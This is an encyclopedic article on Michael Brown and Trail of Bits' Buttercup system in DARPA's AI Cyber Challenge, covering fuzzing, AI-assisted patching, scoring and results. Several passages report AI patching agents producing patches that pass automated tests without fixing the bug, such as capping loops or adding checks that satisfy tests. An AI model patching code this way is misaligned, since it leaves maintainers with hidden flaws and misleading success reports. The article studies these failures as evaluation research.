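# Michael Brown of Trail of Bits on AI for finding and patching software vulnerabilities

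## Michael Brown's work and the rules of the AI Cyber Challenge

Michael Brown is a security researcher who uses machine learning to find flaws in software. He is best known for leading the Trail of Bits team in the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), a competition that two US government research agencies, DARPA for defence and ARPA-H for health, ran from 2023 to 2025. Each contestant built a cyber reasoning system, a program that finds, proves and patches software vulnerabilities on its own. The rules prohibited human interaction during the scored runs. Brown's team came second with a system called Buttercup (Trail of Bits, 2025).

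### From the army to AI security

Brown studied computer science at the University of Cincinnati and then spent eight years in the US Army. He flew the UH-60M Black Hawk helicopter and served as an aviation mission survivability officer, according to RSA Conference's speaker biography, *Michael Brown*. He returned to computing through an online master's degree at Georgia Tech, as he told the Open Source Security Foundation's podcast, *What's in the SOSS?* (2026). He stayed on for doctoral research but left with only the dissertation unwritten. He also worked at the Georgia Tech Research Institute, the university's applied research arm. The Org's career profile, *Michael Brown*, dates his army service to 2009–2017 and his time at the institute to 2017–2021.

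Brown's first DARPA programme dates from 2019, before "AI" had come to mean almost exclusively language models, which are trained to predict text and code. At Georgia Tech, he built a vulnerability finder called *VulChecker* with Mirsky, Macon and colleagues. Earlier deep-learning tools could flag a function or larger stretch of code that probably contained a flaw, but the developer then had to find it. VulChecker was meant to identify the line and the kind of flaw.

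In September 2021 Brown joined Trail of Bits, a security research firm with government and commercial clients. He became a principal security engineer there and head of research on AI and machine-learning security. His posts for the company's blog include its 2023 submission to the White House on AI priorities. He was the lead designer of Buttercup, with Ian Smith as co-designer. He has since become head of research at RunSybil, which is building an automated platform for offensive security.

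### The basic terms, through one bug

Suppose a photo program stores a title inside each picture file, and reads it back with these three lines of C:

```c
char title[64];              // room for 64 bytes
unsigned char n = data[0];   // length, as stated in the file
memcpy(title, data + 1, n);  // copy n bytes
```

The first byte of the field gives the length of the title, and the program copies that many bytes into a 64-byte buffer, a fixed-size stretch of memory. One byte can hold any number up to 255, so a file with a 200-byte title makes the program write 136 bytes past the end of the buffer, overwriting whatever is next to it. Often the program just crashes, but an attacker who chooses those 136 bytes carefully may get it to run the attacker's own instructions. That makes the mistake a vulnerability, a flaw that somebody can exploit to do harm.

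A fuzzer looks for such mistakes by running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs to make it fail. It starts from a seed, here perhaps a valid file with the title "Beach", and changes, deletes and repeats bytes. People operate photo programs through menus and mouse clicks, so the fuzzer also needs a harness, a small program that passes its inputs directly to the code under test. Eventually the fuzzer produces a file with a long title and a length byte of 200. The program may still keep running if the memory it has overwritten doesn't matter at that moment. The test version therefore includes a sanitizer, a check that halts the program at the first byte written outside the buffer and reports the error. The file is then a proof of vulnerability, an input that reproducibly triggers the flaw.

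Static analysis, by contrast, means examining the code without running it. A static analyser could flag the third line above because the length comes from the file and nothing compares it with 64. It would also flag many harmless copies whose length an earlier function has already checked. DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) Request for Comments (RFC)* (2023), the first draft of the contest rules, gives a real example from the Linux kernel. The kernel used one number in a network packet to decide how much memory to reserve and another to decide how much data to copy, so an attacker could declare a small size and send a long key. A fairly simple static query returned 60 candidates, including this flaw.

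The last term is the patch, a change to the source code meant to remove the vulnerability and keep the program's other behaviour. One extra line before the copy would patch the photo program by rejecting any title longer than 64 bytes. Deleting the copy would also stop the crash, but then no picture would have a title. DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) rules out fixes of that sort, and gives the example of fixing a memory error by removing every call to the function that frees memory.

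### The tasks of the final

Forty-two teams entered the semifinal in August 2024, and seven reached the final. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) examines the organisers' records and the finalists' code, and traces each task in the final to an ordinary event in a software project.

The full scan task was modeled on reviewing a new release, where all the code should be examined, so vulnerabilities could be anywhere in it. The delta scan was modeled on reviewing a change when developers merge it, and a system had to find vulnerabilities that the change had introduced or exposed. An old flaw therefore counted if the change exposed it. For example, if the title-reading code had sat for years in a part of the photo program that was switched off, its bug counted when a change switched that part on.

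The third task was to assess warnings from static analysers. During a round, the organisers sent out warnings in a standard format, SARIF, without a triggering input, and each system had to judge whether a warning described a real vulnerability at the place it named. Eight of the 13 warnings in the final were valid. A system could also submit a bundle linking the proof, patch or SARIF report for the same vulnerability, so that a maintainer would receive one coherent report.

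The scored part of the final comprised 48 challenges, 16 of them full scans and 32 delta scans, drawn from widely used C and Java projects such as curl, Wireshark and Apache PDFBox. The organisers inserted 63 vulnerabilities, and previously unknown flaws also earned points. Every flaw had to cause a crash that one of the supplied harnesses could reach, so the contest measured skill at a large but particular class of flaws. A bug that showed one user another user's records, for example, would have earned nothing unless a sanitizer turned it into a crash.

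In the final, each team had $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for language models, for around 143 hours of operation. The semifinal had allowed only four hours per project, three computers of moderate size and $100 of model credits, according to *Winning the AIxCC Qualification Round* by Theori, another finalist. In Trail of Bits' *Kicking off AIxCC’s Finals with Buttercup* (2025), Brown welcomed the larger budget and the permission to use custom models, saying they would let teams build something closer to a practical tool than to an academic proof of concept.

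### How the scoring worked

| Submission | Points | What earns them |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of vulnerability | 1 to 2 | The input reliably reproduces a crash |
| Patch | 3 to 6 | The patch removes a vulnerability and the program still passes its tests |
| Judgement of a SARIF report | 0.5 to 1 | The system correctly calls the report valid or invalid |
| Bundle | −7 to +7 | All the linked items belong to the same vulnerability |

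Zhang and colleagues explain that the weights reflect how much developer time each item saves or wastes. A patch saves more time than a proof because it fixes the vulnerability rather than only showing that it exists.

The organisers also tested patches more strictly. They pooled the crashing inputs from all the teams, added their own, and ran each patch against every input that triggered the same vulnerability. For example, if a team's proof used a 200-byte title, a patch that rejected only titles of exactly that length would have blocked the proof but failed on a rival's file with a 90-byte title. A system could earn patch points without submitting a proof of its own.

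The ranges in the first three rows come from a clock. A submission made at once earned full value, one made at the deadline earned half, and the value fell in a straight line in between:

time multiplier = 0.5 + (time left) / (2 × total time)

A correct bundle of a proof and a patch earned a bonus of half their combined value, and a correctly linked SARIF report added up to 3 points, so the maximum was 0.5 × (2 + 6) + 3 = 7. A wrong bundle lost points, with a worst case of −7 according to Zhang and colleagues. The wording of DARPA's guide suggests −4, since it sets the SARIF part to zero for any bundle with a wrong link.

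For each challenge the organisers then multiplied the total by an accuracy multiplier. With r as the share of a system's submissions that were accurate, the official formula is

accuracy multiplier = 1 − (1 − r)⁴

Because of the fourth power, the loss is very small at first. It is 0.01% at 90% accuracy, about 6% at 50%, about 13% at 40% and 41% at 20%. A second proof of the same vulnerability did not count against r. Nor did a patch that built correctly but broke one of the program's tests, because developers normally revise patches after such failures. A patch that left the crash in place did count, as did one that the same system later replaced.

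If the photo program were a challenge with a 12-hour window, a system that submitted a working proof after three hours would earn 2 × 0.875 = 1.75 points, and a working patch after six hours would earn 6 × 0.75 = 4.5. Linking the two in a bundle would add 3.125, for a total of 9.375. Suppose the system also submitted one proof that did not reproduce and two patches that did not stop the crash. Three of its six submissions (the working proof, the working patch and the bundle) would then be accurate, so the multiplier would be 0.9375 and the final score about 8.8.

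The three failures together lowered the score by less than 0.6 points, so it made sense to keep trying to produce a patch. But if a careless bundle had paired the proof with a patch for a different vulnerability, it would have counted as −3.125 and as a fourth inaccurate submission, and the score would have dropped to about 2.5.

### Brown's comments on the draft rules

DARPA first proposed different rules. Its December 2023 draft invited public comments of up to 400 words, and Trail of Bits sent some. Brown set out the company's position at greater length in *Our thoughts on AIxCC's competition format*, published on 18 January 2024.

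Brown was broadly in favour of the AI Cyber Challenge. DARPA's earlier contest for automated systems, the Cyber Grand Challenge of 2014–2016, had used programs written for a special-purpose operating system. The new contest would use real software, with source code, in several programming languages, which Brown called a major step towards realism. He also expected the emphasis on AI to open up approaches to problems that conventional program analysis had been unable to solve.

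His main worry was memorisation. The draft's sample challenge put the 2021 Linux flaw, which had a public patch, a public exploit and detailed write-ups, back into a recent kernel. Commercial language models had almost certainly been trained on such material. Systems built on them would then score well in the contest but, Brown argued, probably struggle outside it. He recommended that DARPA avoid any vulnerability disclosed before the models' training cut-off. DARPA's *AIxCC Semifinal Competition (ASC) Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2024) partly met this recommendation by limiting vulnerabilities based on existing ones to less than a third of those planted. For the final, the organisers wrote most of the vulnerabilities by hand, though they often drew on old flaws.

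That dealt with the planted flaws but not with the code around them. Brown later told OpenSSF that open-source projects are in the training data of all the large models, so a model asked to patch contest code had seen that code before. He thought this made patching somewhat easier.

Brown also objected to naming projects in advance. Teams could study them for months and tune their fuzzers and models to them, and the resulting systems would need a lot of manual work before they ran on anything else. He wanted DARPA to keep at least 65% of the challenges secret before each stage. In the semifinal, DARPA still announced the Linux kernel and the automation server Jenkins beforehand but held back some of the others. In the final, it disclosed none in advance, which went further than Brown's proposal.

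He also feared that correct findings would be rejected because of how they were classified. The draft rules required a system to name the sanitizer its proof would trigger, but the standard catalogue of software weaknesses has overlapping entries. The photo bug is an "out-of-bounds write", but it also fits the broader entry for any operation outside a buffer. If each entry had its own sanitizer and only one counted as right, a valid proof could score zero. DARPA kept the matching rule for the semifinal but dropped it for the final, where a reproducible crash was enough even if no sanitizer had caused it.

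It is hard to say how much Brown's comments influenced these changes. DARPA credited the semifinal revisions to public feedback in general, and other commenters may well have raised the same points.

Brown asked for the score to reflect the speed and memory use of the patched program, because maintainers will not accept a correct patch that makes their software unusably slow. The draft rules did not measure this, though they did offer a 5% bonus for tidy code, which DARPA removed before the semifinal. By the final, the organisers could recognise low performance overhead with an honourable mention, but it never affected the score. A patch that slowed a program badly could still earn all six points as long as the program passed its tests.

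## How Buttercup finds and patches vulnerabilities

Buttercup is a chain of specialised programs, only some of which call a language model. In OpenSSF's *Buttercup's Hybrid Approach* (2026), Brown recalled that he and Ian Smith split the contest into "five or six things" the system had to do well, then chose the best technique for each. Trail of Bits' *Buckle Up, Buttercup* (2025), the slides for the team's talk at the hacker convention DEF CON, groups them into four jobs: prove that a vulnerability exists, collect the code that explains it, write and check a patch, and coordinate all of this to get the most points from the budget. In the slides, the team also warns against expecting LLMs "to do things they aren't good at."

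Buttercup's first concept was much more ambitious. On the podcast Unsupervised Learning, in *A Conversation with Michael Brown About Designing AI Systems* (2025), Brown said the budget and the rules forced the team to cut it down. For instance, the rules barred a plan to train a model further on information about open-source projects. DARPA also settled its rules late, which left about three months to build the semifinal version and six to build the final one, a near-total rewrite that followed the same plan. Brown had about ten engineers, all part-time. Separate modules let small groups work in parallel and let the team replace one technique without disturbing the others.

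### Which jobs suit a language model

Brown distinguishes problems with a "prescriptive" solution from those with a "descriptive" one. If a programmer can write down the steps, the solution is prescriptive and a computer should follow them. Recognising a cat in a photograph needs a descriptive solution. Nobody can write down the steps for it, but a computer can learn from millions of photographs of cats.

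Fuzzing is prescriptive in this sense, because the method is to try inputs until one crashes the program. Patching is descriptive, with no general recipe for repairing a bug apart from obvious cases such as a missing length check. But language models have trained on the huge number of small bug fixes in the public histories of open-source projects.

Brown also wanted models to start from an established fact. He described an unpublished experiment in which a colleague took code with a formal proof of correctness and asked a language model several hundred times where the vulnerability was. The model named one every time. When asked instead whether there was a vulnerability, it made fewer mistakes but still many. Brown didn't name the model or give an error rate for the second question, so the experiment is weak evidence about models in general. It does explain why Buttercup gives its patching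 models a crash that has already happened and has them stop it from happening again, rather than having them decide whether a bug exists.

### The argument from compounding errors

If a job takes n steps in sequence and each step succeeds independently with probability p, the whole job succeeds with probability pⁿ. Five steps that are each 90% reliable all succeed only 59% of the time. At 99% reliability, they all succeed about 95% of the time.

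In Brown's example, a chain of 15 steps that each succeed 99% of the time succeeds 86% of the time overall. If ordinary code handles 12 of the steps and never fails, three uncertain steps remain and the overall success rate rises to 97%. A system that handles 100 jobs a day would then fail on three of them instead of 14.

He had taught the same calculation to junior helicopter pilots. A unit that flies five times a day, with a 1% chance of losing an aircraft on each flight, would lose one about every 20 days, even though a 1% risk may sound acceptable.

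Ordinary code sometimes fails too. In the second of three practice rounds before the final, Buttercup's vulnerability-discovery component could not handle the length of a filename, and the system went down after three of 18 challenges. But a bug like that causes the same failure every time, so an engineer can find it and fix it permanently. Trail of Bits later reran the round, and Buttercup succeeded on every challenge.

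Checking after each step also lets the system retry failures, which makes the whole sequence more likely to succeed. Suppose a step works 90% of the time, a perfect check catches every failure, and the system gets three attempts. All three attempts fail one time in a thousand, so five such steps all succeed 99.5% of the time. The real gain is smaller, because a model that has misunderstood a bug will often misunderstand it again, and no check is perfect. Even so, the check keeps a bad result from becoming the starting point of the next step.

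Brown wanted ordinary code to do the checking. He gave the example of a five-step task in which steps three and four suit a language model, and a developer is tempted to hand over the other three as well. A mistake in step one or two would then spoil the input to step three. Step five is usually the check on the result, and a model checking its own work tends to approve it or, if the question is phrased differently, to find faults that don't exist. When Trail of Bits (2024) introduced the semifinal version of Buttercup, it described using fuzzing and other conventional tests to decide whether an uncertain model output is right.

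Mistakes in a long chain of tasks can also affect later steps, because everything in a model's context window, which holds the text it is working from, influences what it generates next. If the model does the third task before the second, Brown said, the misplaced work stays in the window and makes it harder for the model to recover. Buttercup therefore gives its models small tasks and only the code they need.

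### From source code to a crash

In the photo program from the previous section, three lines of C copy a title of up to 255 bytes into a 64-byte buffer. As Trail of Bits explains in *Buttercup is now open-source!*, Buttercup would start by building the program with and without sanitizers. It is designed for projects set up for OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source software, so the harnesses already exist. It then starts many copies of a standard fuzzer, libFuzzer for C or Jazzer for Java. Each copy picks a harness, runs for a short time and adds its best inputs to a shared collection.

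Building the software probably hurt Buttercup more in the final than any hard bug did. The network analyser Wireshark had 47 harnesses of about 21 GB each, roughly a terabyte in total. Zhang and colleagues think these most likely filled the disks, after which Buttercup almost stopped scoring. The choice of sanitizer also matters. One flaw in the video decoder dav1d was an arithmetic overflow, which the usual memory sanitizer doesn't detect. Several teams had included the right sanitizer, but only Buttercup handled the flaw correctly.

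The fuzzer can also get stuck at a check it must pass to reach more of the program's code. Suppose the photo program looks for a title only after the four-byte marker `TITL`, and none of the fuzzer's sample pictures has a title. Even if the fuzzer always changed the right four bytes, a random guess would match only once in 256⁴ (about 4.3 billion) tries. At 10,000 tries a second, one processor core would need five days on average. If the program compares all four bytes at once, a guess with three correct bytes fails in the same way as a guess with none, so the fuzzer gets no feedback that it is closer.

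Buttercup's answer is to have a language model read the harness and the surrounding code, and write a short Python program that produces a suitable seed. For the photo program it might look like this:

```python
title = b"Beach"
seed = b"TITL" + bytes([len(title)]) + title
```

The resulting file gets past the marker, so the fuzzer only has to change the length byte. Of its 256 possible values, 191 are above 64 and overflow the buffer. A script also has an advantage over a file that the model writes byte by byte, because Python can calculate lengths or compress data exactly.

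A simple marker is the easiest barrier for a fuzzer to get past, since the fuzzer can also try constants copied from the source code. Zhang and colleagues list harder barriers in the final, including compressed data, URL encoding and text that had to match a complicated pattern. Models could work out many of these from the code, but they failed on some chains of cryptographic steps in curl, where small errors accumulated across steps.

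According to Trail of Bits, the seed generator writes the first seeds for a harness, writes seeds to reach more of a chosen function, and looks for vulnerabilities itself and tries to prove them. The last task is the most expensive because the model explores the code thoroughly and tests one hypothesis after another.

That task is slightly at odds with Brown's view, repeated to OpenSSF, that language models are poor at finding crashing inputs just by reading code. But Buttercup checks the model's guess by running the input to see whether the program crashes, and a failed input can still be useful to the fuzzer as a seed.

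Some evidence suggests that the combination works. Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary parallel fuzzing, without language models, on the final's 63 planted vulnerabilities. It found 30 of the 40 in C but only four of the 23 in Java, where inputs tend to have more structure. Six finalists, including Buttercup, each found between seven and 16 vulnerabilities that this fuzzing had missed. The researchers attribute this mainly to language models, though they did not rerun any finalist's system with its models switched off.

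### Sorting the crashes

When an input triggers a sanitizer, crashes the program or makes it time out, Buttercup records the input as a proof of vulnerability. One bug can produce hundreds of these proofs, so Buttercup first compares their stack traces, the lists of function calls in progress at the crash. It drops traces it has already seen and groups similar ones.

Once Buttercup has a patch, it can better test whether two crashes come from the same bug. If the photo program reads titles for both previews and printing, the same bug will produce two different traces, but one length check will stop both crashes. Buttercup then treats the crashes as one vulnerability and rebuilds its bundles to match.

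If this sorting splits one bug in two, the system may submit a second patch for the same flaw and lose accuracy. If it merges two bugs, one may never get a patch. The organisers planted five overflows in one function of the proxy program shadowsocks-libev, and their traces differed only in line numbers, so coarse grouping could not separate them. Infinite loops are even harder to tell apart, because nearly all timeouts look alike. A flaw in the Linux system manager systemd appeared only on the second run of the same input, so systems that ran the input once to confirm the flaw threw away a valid proof.

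Buttercup was just as strict with SARIF reports. It marked a warning valid only if one of its own crashes matched the warning's location, and it had no way to mark a warning invalid. As a result, it judged only one of the 13 warnings, and it was correct on that one.

### From a crash to a patch

The crash report for the photo bug would point to the line that copies the title. To fix the bug, a language model also needs information about the buffer's size and where the length comes from. Buttercup gets this from a representation of the program that it builds with two conventional tools. Tree-sitter parses the source into functions, types and statements, and CodeQuery makes the code searchable. The language models can then retrieve a particular function or type instead of reading the whole project.

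Such an index can fail to trace a call when the program chooses which function to call only at run time. Zhang and colleagues cite two curl vulnerabilities of this kind that finalists' systems still found through reasoning.

The patcher consists of several agents, which are language models that each have a role, instructions and tools. For the photo program, the work would go roughly as follows:

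1. The root-cause agent studies up to 15 inputs that trigger the bug and concludes that nothing compares the stated length with the size of the buffer.
2. The strategy agent chooses a fix, perhaps to reject titles longer than 64 bytes.
3. The patch-writing agent receives the relevant snippets, each labelled with its file and line numbers, and returns the old and new code. This spares it from writing a complete patch file, in which one wrong line number can be fatal.
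4. Buttercup builds the patched program, reruns up to 15 crashing inputs for each sanitizer and runs the project's own tests.
5. If something fails, the reflection agent works out why and advises on the next attempt.

Python code passes most results from one agent to the next in a fixed order, but when an error occurs, a language model decides what to do next. This exception fits Brown's rule quite well, because failures come in too many forms for a programmer to list them all beforehand.

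Published counts of the agents differ. Trail of Bits counts "seven distinct AI agents" without naming them, while Zhang and colleagues count four: root cause, strategy, patch creation and reflection. The DEF CON slides list only three roles, a software engineer, a security engineer and a quality engineer. The most likely explanation is that the company also counted supporting roles, such as fetching code or running tests, while the researchers counted the main stages of the pipeline. These two counts also come from different releases, since the company's post introduced the standalone version for laptops and Zhang and colleagues examined the code submitted to the final.

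The patcher's most persistent weakness is that a bad patch can pass every test. Zhang and colleagues gave the planted vulnerabilities to two simpler patching agents, one of them Anthropic's general-purpose Claude Code. When experts read the patches that had passed all the automatic checks, they rejected 38% of Claude Code's and 46% of the other agent's. Some patches put an arbitrary limit on an infinite loop without fixing its cause. One stopped a crash in an image library but gave the edges of pictures the wrong colours. Buttercup did better, but about a fifth of its counted patches were still wrong.

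Buttercup also relies heavily on crashes to patch bugs. According to Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025), it never submitted a patch without a proof, so it earned no points for bugs it could detect but not trigger. Even with a proof, a timeout is hard to work from because it gives little information about where the fault is. Every finalist's patcher and both comparison agents failed to fix the same seven Java vulnerabilities, four of which were infinite loops.

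### Why Buttercup used cheaper models

Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer. They weren't available for the semifinal, so Brown's team programmed the steps itself, including what to do first, which tool to use, and when to test. The team considered reasoning models for the final but decided against them. Brown told Unsupervised Learning that, at best, such a model would work out the same steps the team's experts had already programmed, and would cost more. Trail of Bits' project page, *Buttercup*, confirms that the system used "exclusively non-reasoning LLMs".

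That choice made frequent model requests affordable. Trail of Bits reports that Buttercup made more than 100,000 requests in the final, at an average of about 20 cents or less each. The choice still rests on the judgement of experienced engineers, because the team has not published a comparison of Buttercup with and without reasoning models.

The team also used different vendors' models. Its slides list OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the preferred model for patching, but according to Zhang and colleagues, the team spent about $20,600 on Anthropic's models and only $600 on OpenAI's. The patcher could use both, and the published figures don't divide the spending by task. Most of the Anthropic money probably went on finding bugs, since the search for vulnerabilities was the most expensive of the seed generator's tasks.

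### Two other designs

Team Atlanta, which won, also combined conventional tools with language models. Brown considered its principles very similar to his, but it built much more. Its system, Atlantis, had separate bug-finding modules for C, for Java and for both together, and these shared their seeds. *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han et al., 2025) describes many techniques that Buttercup lacked, including a model trained specifically to find the code a patch needs. Atlantis had eight patching agents, two of them existing open-source agents, and stopped as soon as any of them produced a patch that passed the checks.

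An ensemble needs only one of its agents to succeed, unlike a chain, where errors compound because every step has to work. If eight agents each had a 50% chance of fixing a bug, and their failures were unrelated, at least one would succeed 99.6% of the time. Real agents tend to fail on the same hard bugs, so the benefit is smaller. Building an ensemble also takes a lot of people, and the Atlantis report has 46 authors.

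Theori, which came third, relied much more on language models. Static analysis produced thousands of possible bugs, and agents decided which were real and tried to write inputs that would trigger them. Failed attempts became seeds for a fuzzer. According to Trail of Bits, which relied on interviews and had not yet seen the code, Theori's system could also patch a bug it had not managed to trigger, and submitted up to two such patches for each patch backed by a proof.

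This let Theori attempt vulnerabilities that Buttercup had to skip, but fewer than a third of Theori's counted patches were correct, and the resulting penalty dropped it from second place to third. Zhang and colleagues trace most of the bad submissions to bursts on a few challenges, so a better limit on repeated attempts might have kept Theori ahead of Buttercup.

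## How Buttercup performed and what became of it

### The 2024 semifinal

In the semifinal, the systems worked on altered versions of five open-source programs: the Linux kernel, the web server nginx, the database SQLite, the automation server Jenkins and Apache Tika, which extracts text from documents. DARPA (2024) awarded $2 million to each of the seven teams that advanced, including Trail of Bits. Zhang and colleagues count 42 entrants, Trail of Bits (2024) counts 39, and DARPA wrote of "nearly 40" systems. The counts may differ because a few registered teams never delivered a system.

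DARPA's programme manager, Andrew Carney, says in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* that the entrants together found 22 of 59 planted vulnerabilities and patched 15. The public leaderboard showed only which team was first to find or patch each bug. Buttercup was first to find three and first to patch six. Six of 15 is a large share for one team, although being first reflects a team's speed more than how many bugs it could handle.

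In the semifinal, a patch earned points only if the same system had proved the vulnerability. Zhang and colleagues note that this rule held back systems that were good at patching but weak at discovery, and the organisers dropped it for the final. The change helped Theori more than Buttercup, which still patched only bugs it had proved.

Trail of Bits concluded from the semifinal that its overall approach worked but that Buttercup needed better testing on Java.

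### Second place in the final

In the August 2025 final, Buttercup found 28 vulnerabilities and patched 19. That earned it 219.4 points, second place and $3 million. All seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted vulnerabilities and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025).

The table combines the scores and accuracy rates from Zhang and colleagues with the costs that Trail of Bits published. "Counted" submissions exclude duplicates.

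| | Team Atlanta | Trail of Bits | Theori |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final score | 392.8 | 219.4 | 210.7 |
| Score before accuracy penalties | 393.2 | 220.0 | 227.0 |
| Correct proofs, out of those counted | 43 of 43 | 28 of 31 | 34 of 55 |
| Correct patches, out of those counted | 31 of 37 | 19 of 24 | 20 of 63 |
| Correct bundles, out of those counted | 35 of 36 | 19 of 19 | 17 of 19 |
| Spending on computing and models | $103,300 | $39,600 | $31,800 |
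| Cost per point | $263 | $181 | $151 |
| Prize | $4 million | $3 million | $1.5 million |

Theori proved more vulnerabilities than Buttercup and produced one more correct patch, but it also submitted 43 wrong ones. It led by seven points before the accuracy multiplier, which reduced Theori's score by 16.3 points and Trail of Bits' by only 0.6. In August 2025, before it had the full data, Trail of Bits guessed that accuracy had been decisive, and this was true of the contest between second and third place.

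Buttercup's 19 correct bundles earned 65 points, about 30% of its total. Bundling probably took little extra skill, because Buttercup starts every patch from a crash, which already links the patch to its proof. Of the eight wrong bundles that Zhang and colleagues found across all the teams, only one paired the wrong items, and the other seven failed because their patches failed.

Buttercup remained weaker on Java, which accounted for 23 of the 63 planted vulnerabilities (37%) but only 29% of Buttercup's points. Theori earned slightly more than half of its points from Java.

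Trail of Bits called Buttercup's $181 per point "remarkable efficiency". That was less than Team Atlanta's $263 and the $379 to $751 of the four lower-placed finalists, but the company's own table shows that Theori spent even less. The gap between Buttercup and Theori is wider per correct patch, at about $2,080 for Buttercup and $1,590 for Theori. Buttercup used less than a third of its $135,000 budget, possibly in part because it did very little in the second half of the contest.

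### The outage

The final ran in seven phases, each with its own batch of challenges. Buttercup was competitive at first but almost stopped scoring after the third phase, probably because the Wireshark task in that phase filled its disks. Zhang and colleagues present this as a hypothesis, since the teams chose which logs to upload and the surviving records are inconclusive. Theori's system stalled one phase later, and the researchers suspect the same task.

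The stoppage came at a bad time, because Wireshark, shadowsocks-libev and systemd together contained 21 of the 63 planted vulnerabilities, all in the third phase or later, and ordinary fuzzing could find most of them. The organisers had designed these challenges to test patching and the sorting of duplicate crashes, so they had not made the bugs especially hard to reach. Team Atlanta built most of its lead in those phases.

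Buttercup had already performed unevenly in the practice rounds. According to the team's Trail of Bits slides, it was the best system in the first round, where it found and patched a vulnerability in both challenges for about $1,000. Early in the second round, a bug triggered by a filename took it down. In the third, it found or patched vulnerabilities in 20 of 26 challenges. The team had rebuilt Buttercup after the semifinal partly to make it more reliable, and they fixed the filename bug. But the scored round used different challenges, and a project as large as Wireshark could still expose a weakness that practice had missed.

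Trail of Bits didn't mention an outage in the slides or its post about the result. It credited Buttercup's second place to accuracy and to scoring in every category. Those strengths explain how Buttercup finished ahead of Theori, but not why it finished 173 points behind Team Atlanta. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the differences in score to stability.

### What "90% accuracy" means

Trail of Bits has put Buttercup's accuracy at "~90%" in its slides and "greater than 90%" in its post about the result. On its Trail of Bits project page, the figure of 90% appears in a passage about proving bugs before reporting them. Zhang and colleagues give 90.3% for proofs but only 79.2% for patches. These numbers fit together once the submissions are counted:

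- **Proofs:** 28 of 31 correct, or 90.3%
- **Patches:** 19 of 24 correct, or 79.2%
- **SARIF judgements:** 1 of 1 correct
- **Bundles:** 19 of 19 correct
- **All submissions:** 67 of 75 correct, or 89.3%

The last figure matches the official scoreboard that Carney presented, which gives Buttercup 89.33%. "About 90%" fairly describes its submissions as a whole, but "greater than 90%" is slightly too high. The proofs, the bundles and the single SARIF judgement each exceeded 90%, but the patches did not. Counting good patches twice, once as patches and again inside bundles, also raises the overall rate. Without the bundles, it would be 48 of 56, or 86%.

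For a maintainer deciding whether to accept a patch from Buttercup, the relevant figure is the 79% of its patches that were counted as correct, though that may be too high. Zhang and colleagues took the finalists' figures from the contest database, where a patch was correct if it stopped the known crashes and the program still passed its tests. The expert review that found so many bad fixes covered only the two comparison agents. Buttercup's 21% error rate is therefore only roughly comparable with Claude Code's 38%, and a similar review might well have rejected some of Buttercup's 19 successes.

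Newer models still have this problem. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six serious real vulnerabilities in 2026. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known route of attack and caused no unwanted change in the program's behaviour. Both models had low success rates. The researchers chose complicated bugs and sometimes gave the models incomplete or incorrect information, so the test was harder than most everyday patching. Still, some patches failed in a familiar way, by adding checks that satisfied the tests but left the cause of the bug in place.

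Trail of Bits was also proud of a patch of more than 300 lines. It believed the patch was the largest in the contest and took it as a sign that Buttercup understood complex code. DARPA confirmed that a patch of that length scored. But length is weak evidence of quality, and a maintainer would have to review every line.

### Could a simpler system have done as well?

In Zhang and colleagues' tests, ordinary fuzzing found 34 of the 63 planted vulnerabilities, using 16 processor cores for up to six hours per harness in each of three runs. The researchers also gave the two comparison agents an input that triggered each bug and several attempts at a patch. Claude Code fixed 33 bugs, and the other agent, a minimal program that searches the code and proposes a patch, fixed 31. The whole patching experiment cost about $340 in model usage.

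The researchers conclude from this that a system that reliably applied such basic techniques under contest conditions would have placed in the top three.

Doing this reliably is harder in the competition than in the laboratory, where nobody had to schedule dozens of projects at once, match patches to proofs or recover from a full disk. The patching agents in the laboratory also received working proofs, which a contestant had to find first. Nobody has built and scored the hypothetical system, and the researchers recommend that future organisers enter a simple baseline alongside the teams.

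Even so, the result makes second place weaker evidence for the value of Buttercup's specialised agents and seed generator, since plain fuzzing and a basic patching agent might have earned a similar rank. It does fit Brown's preference for conventional tools wherever they work. Buttercup was already fairly close to the simple system the researchers describe, but it lacked that system's stability in the final.

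The study has an obvious conflict of interest. Taesoo Kim of Team Atlanta, which won the contest, started and directed it. Many of the other authors are also on the team, and a gift from the team helped pay for the study. Other authors come from two other finalist teams and from Kudu Dynamics, the contest's organiser. Brown is not an author, but he gave feedback and took part in discussions. All seven teams received draft sections to check.

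The scores and accuracy rates are the most reliable part, because they come from official data and match what Trail of Bits published. The explanations involve more judgement, though the outage theory favours a rival by implying that Buttercup's score understates what it could do. The authors also report an embarrassing failure of their own system, Atlantis, which produced nothing on any challenge based on the Java library Apache POI.

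### The open-source release

The rules required every finalist to publish its contest code. Brown told OpenSSF that not everyone could use this version of Buttercup, which ran across many cloud machines. So the team spent the month between submitting its code and the awards working on a standalone version for a laptop.

That version needs at least eight processor cores, 16 GB of memory, 100 GB of free disk space and an account with a model provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic. It works best on Linux with an Intel or AMD processor and only partly works on Macs with ARM chips. Users can cap spending, which is useful because an automated system can run up a large bill unattended. The release includes a sample project with a planted bug, which Trail of Bits says Buttercup finds and patches in less than ten minutes. Brown said $100 of model credit was enough for a demonstration.

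The minimum hardware won't suit every project. In the final, Wireshark needed about ten times the minimum 100 GB of free disk space. Developers whose software has no harnesses need to write some before using Buttercup.

Brown said the company would keep a "pretty significant portion" of the $3 million to maintain the standalone version, but he did not name a sum. By about a month after the release, the company had updated that version and accepted a few small contributions from outsiders. It does not maintain the two contest versions.

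This put Buttercup ahead of several rivals. In *OSS-CRS*, Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the code of all seven finalists and described the systems as "largely unusable" outside their original teams. Each team had built its own version of the same basic services, such as budget tracking. The released contest systems also depended on a cloud environment that the organisers had since shut down. Atlantis, for example, needed more than 20 virtual machines. The systems were so tightly integrated that nobody could easily combine a fuzzer from one with a patcher from another.

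Buttercup's standalone version largely removes the need for the cloud, and Chin and colleagues list it among the systems that can run locally. But a researcher who wants only Buttercup's patcher still has to separate it from the rest of the system.

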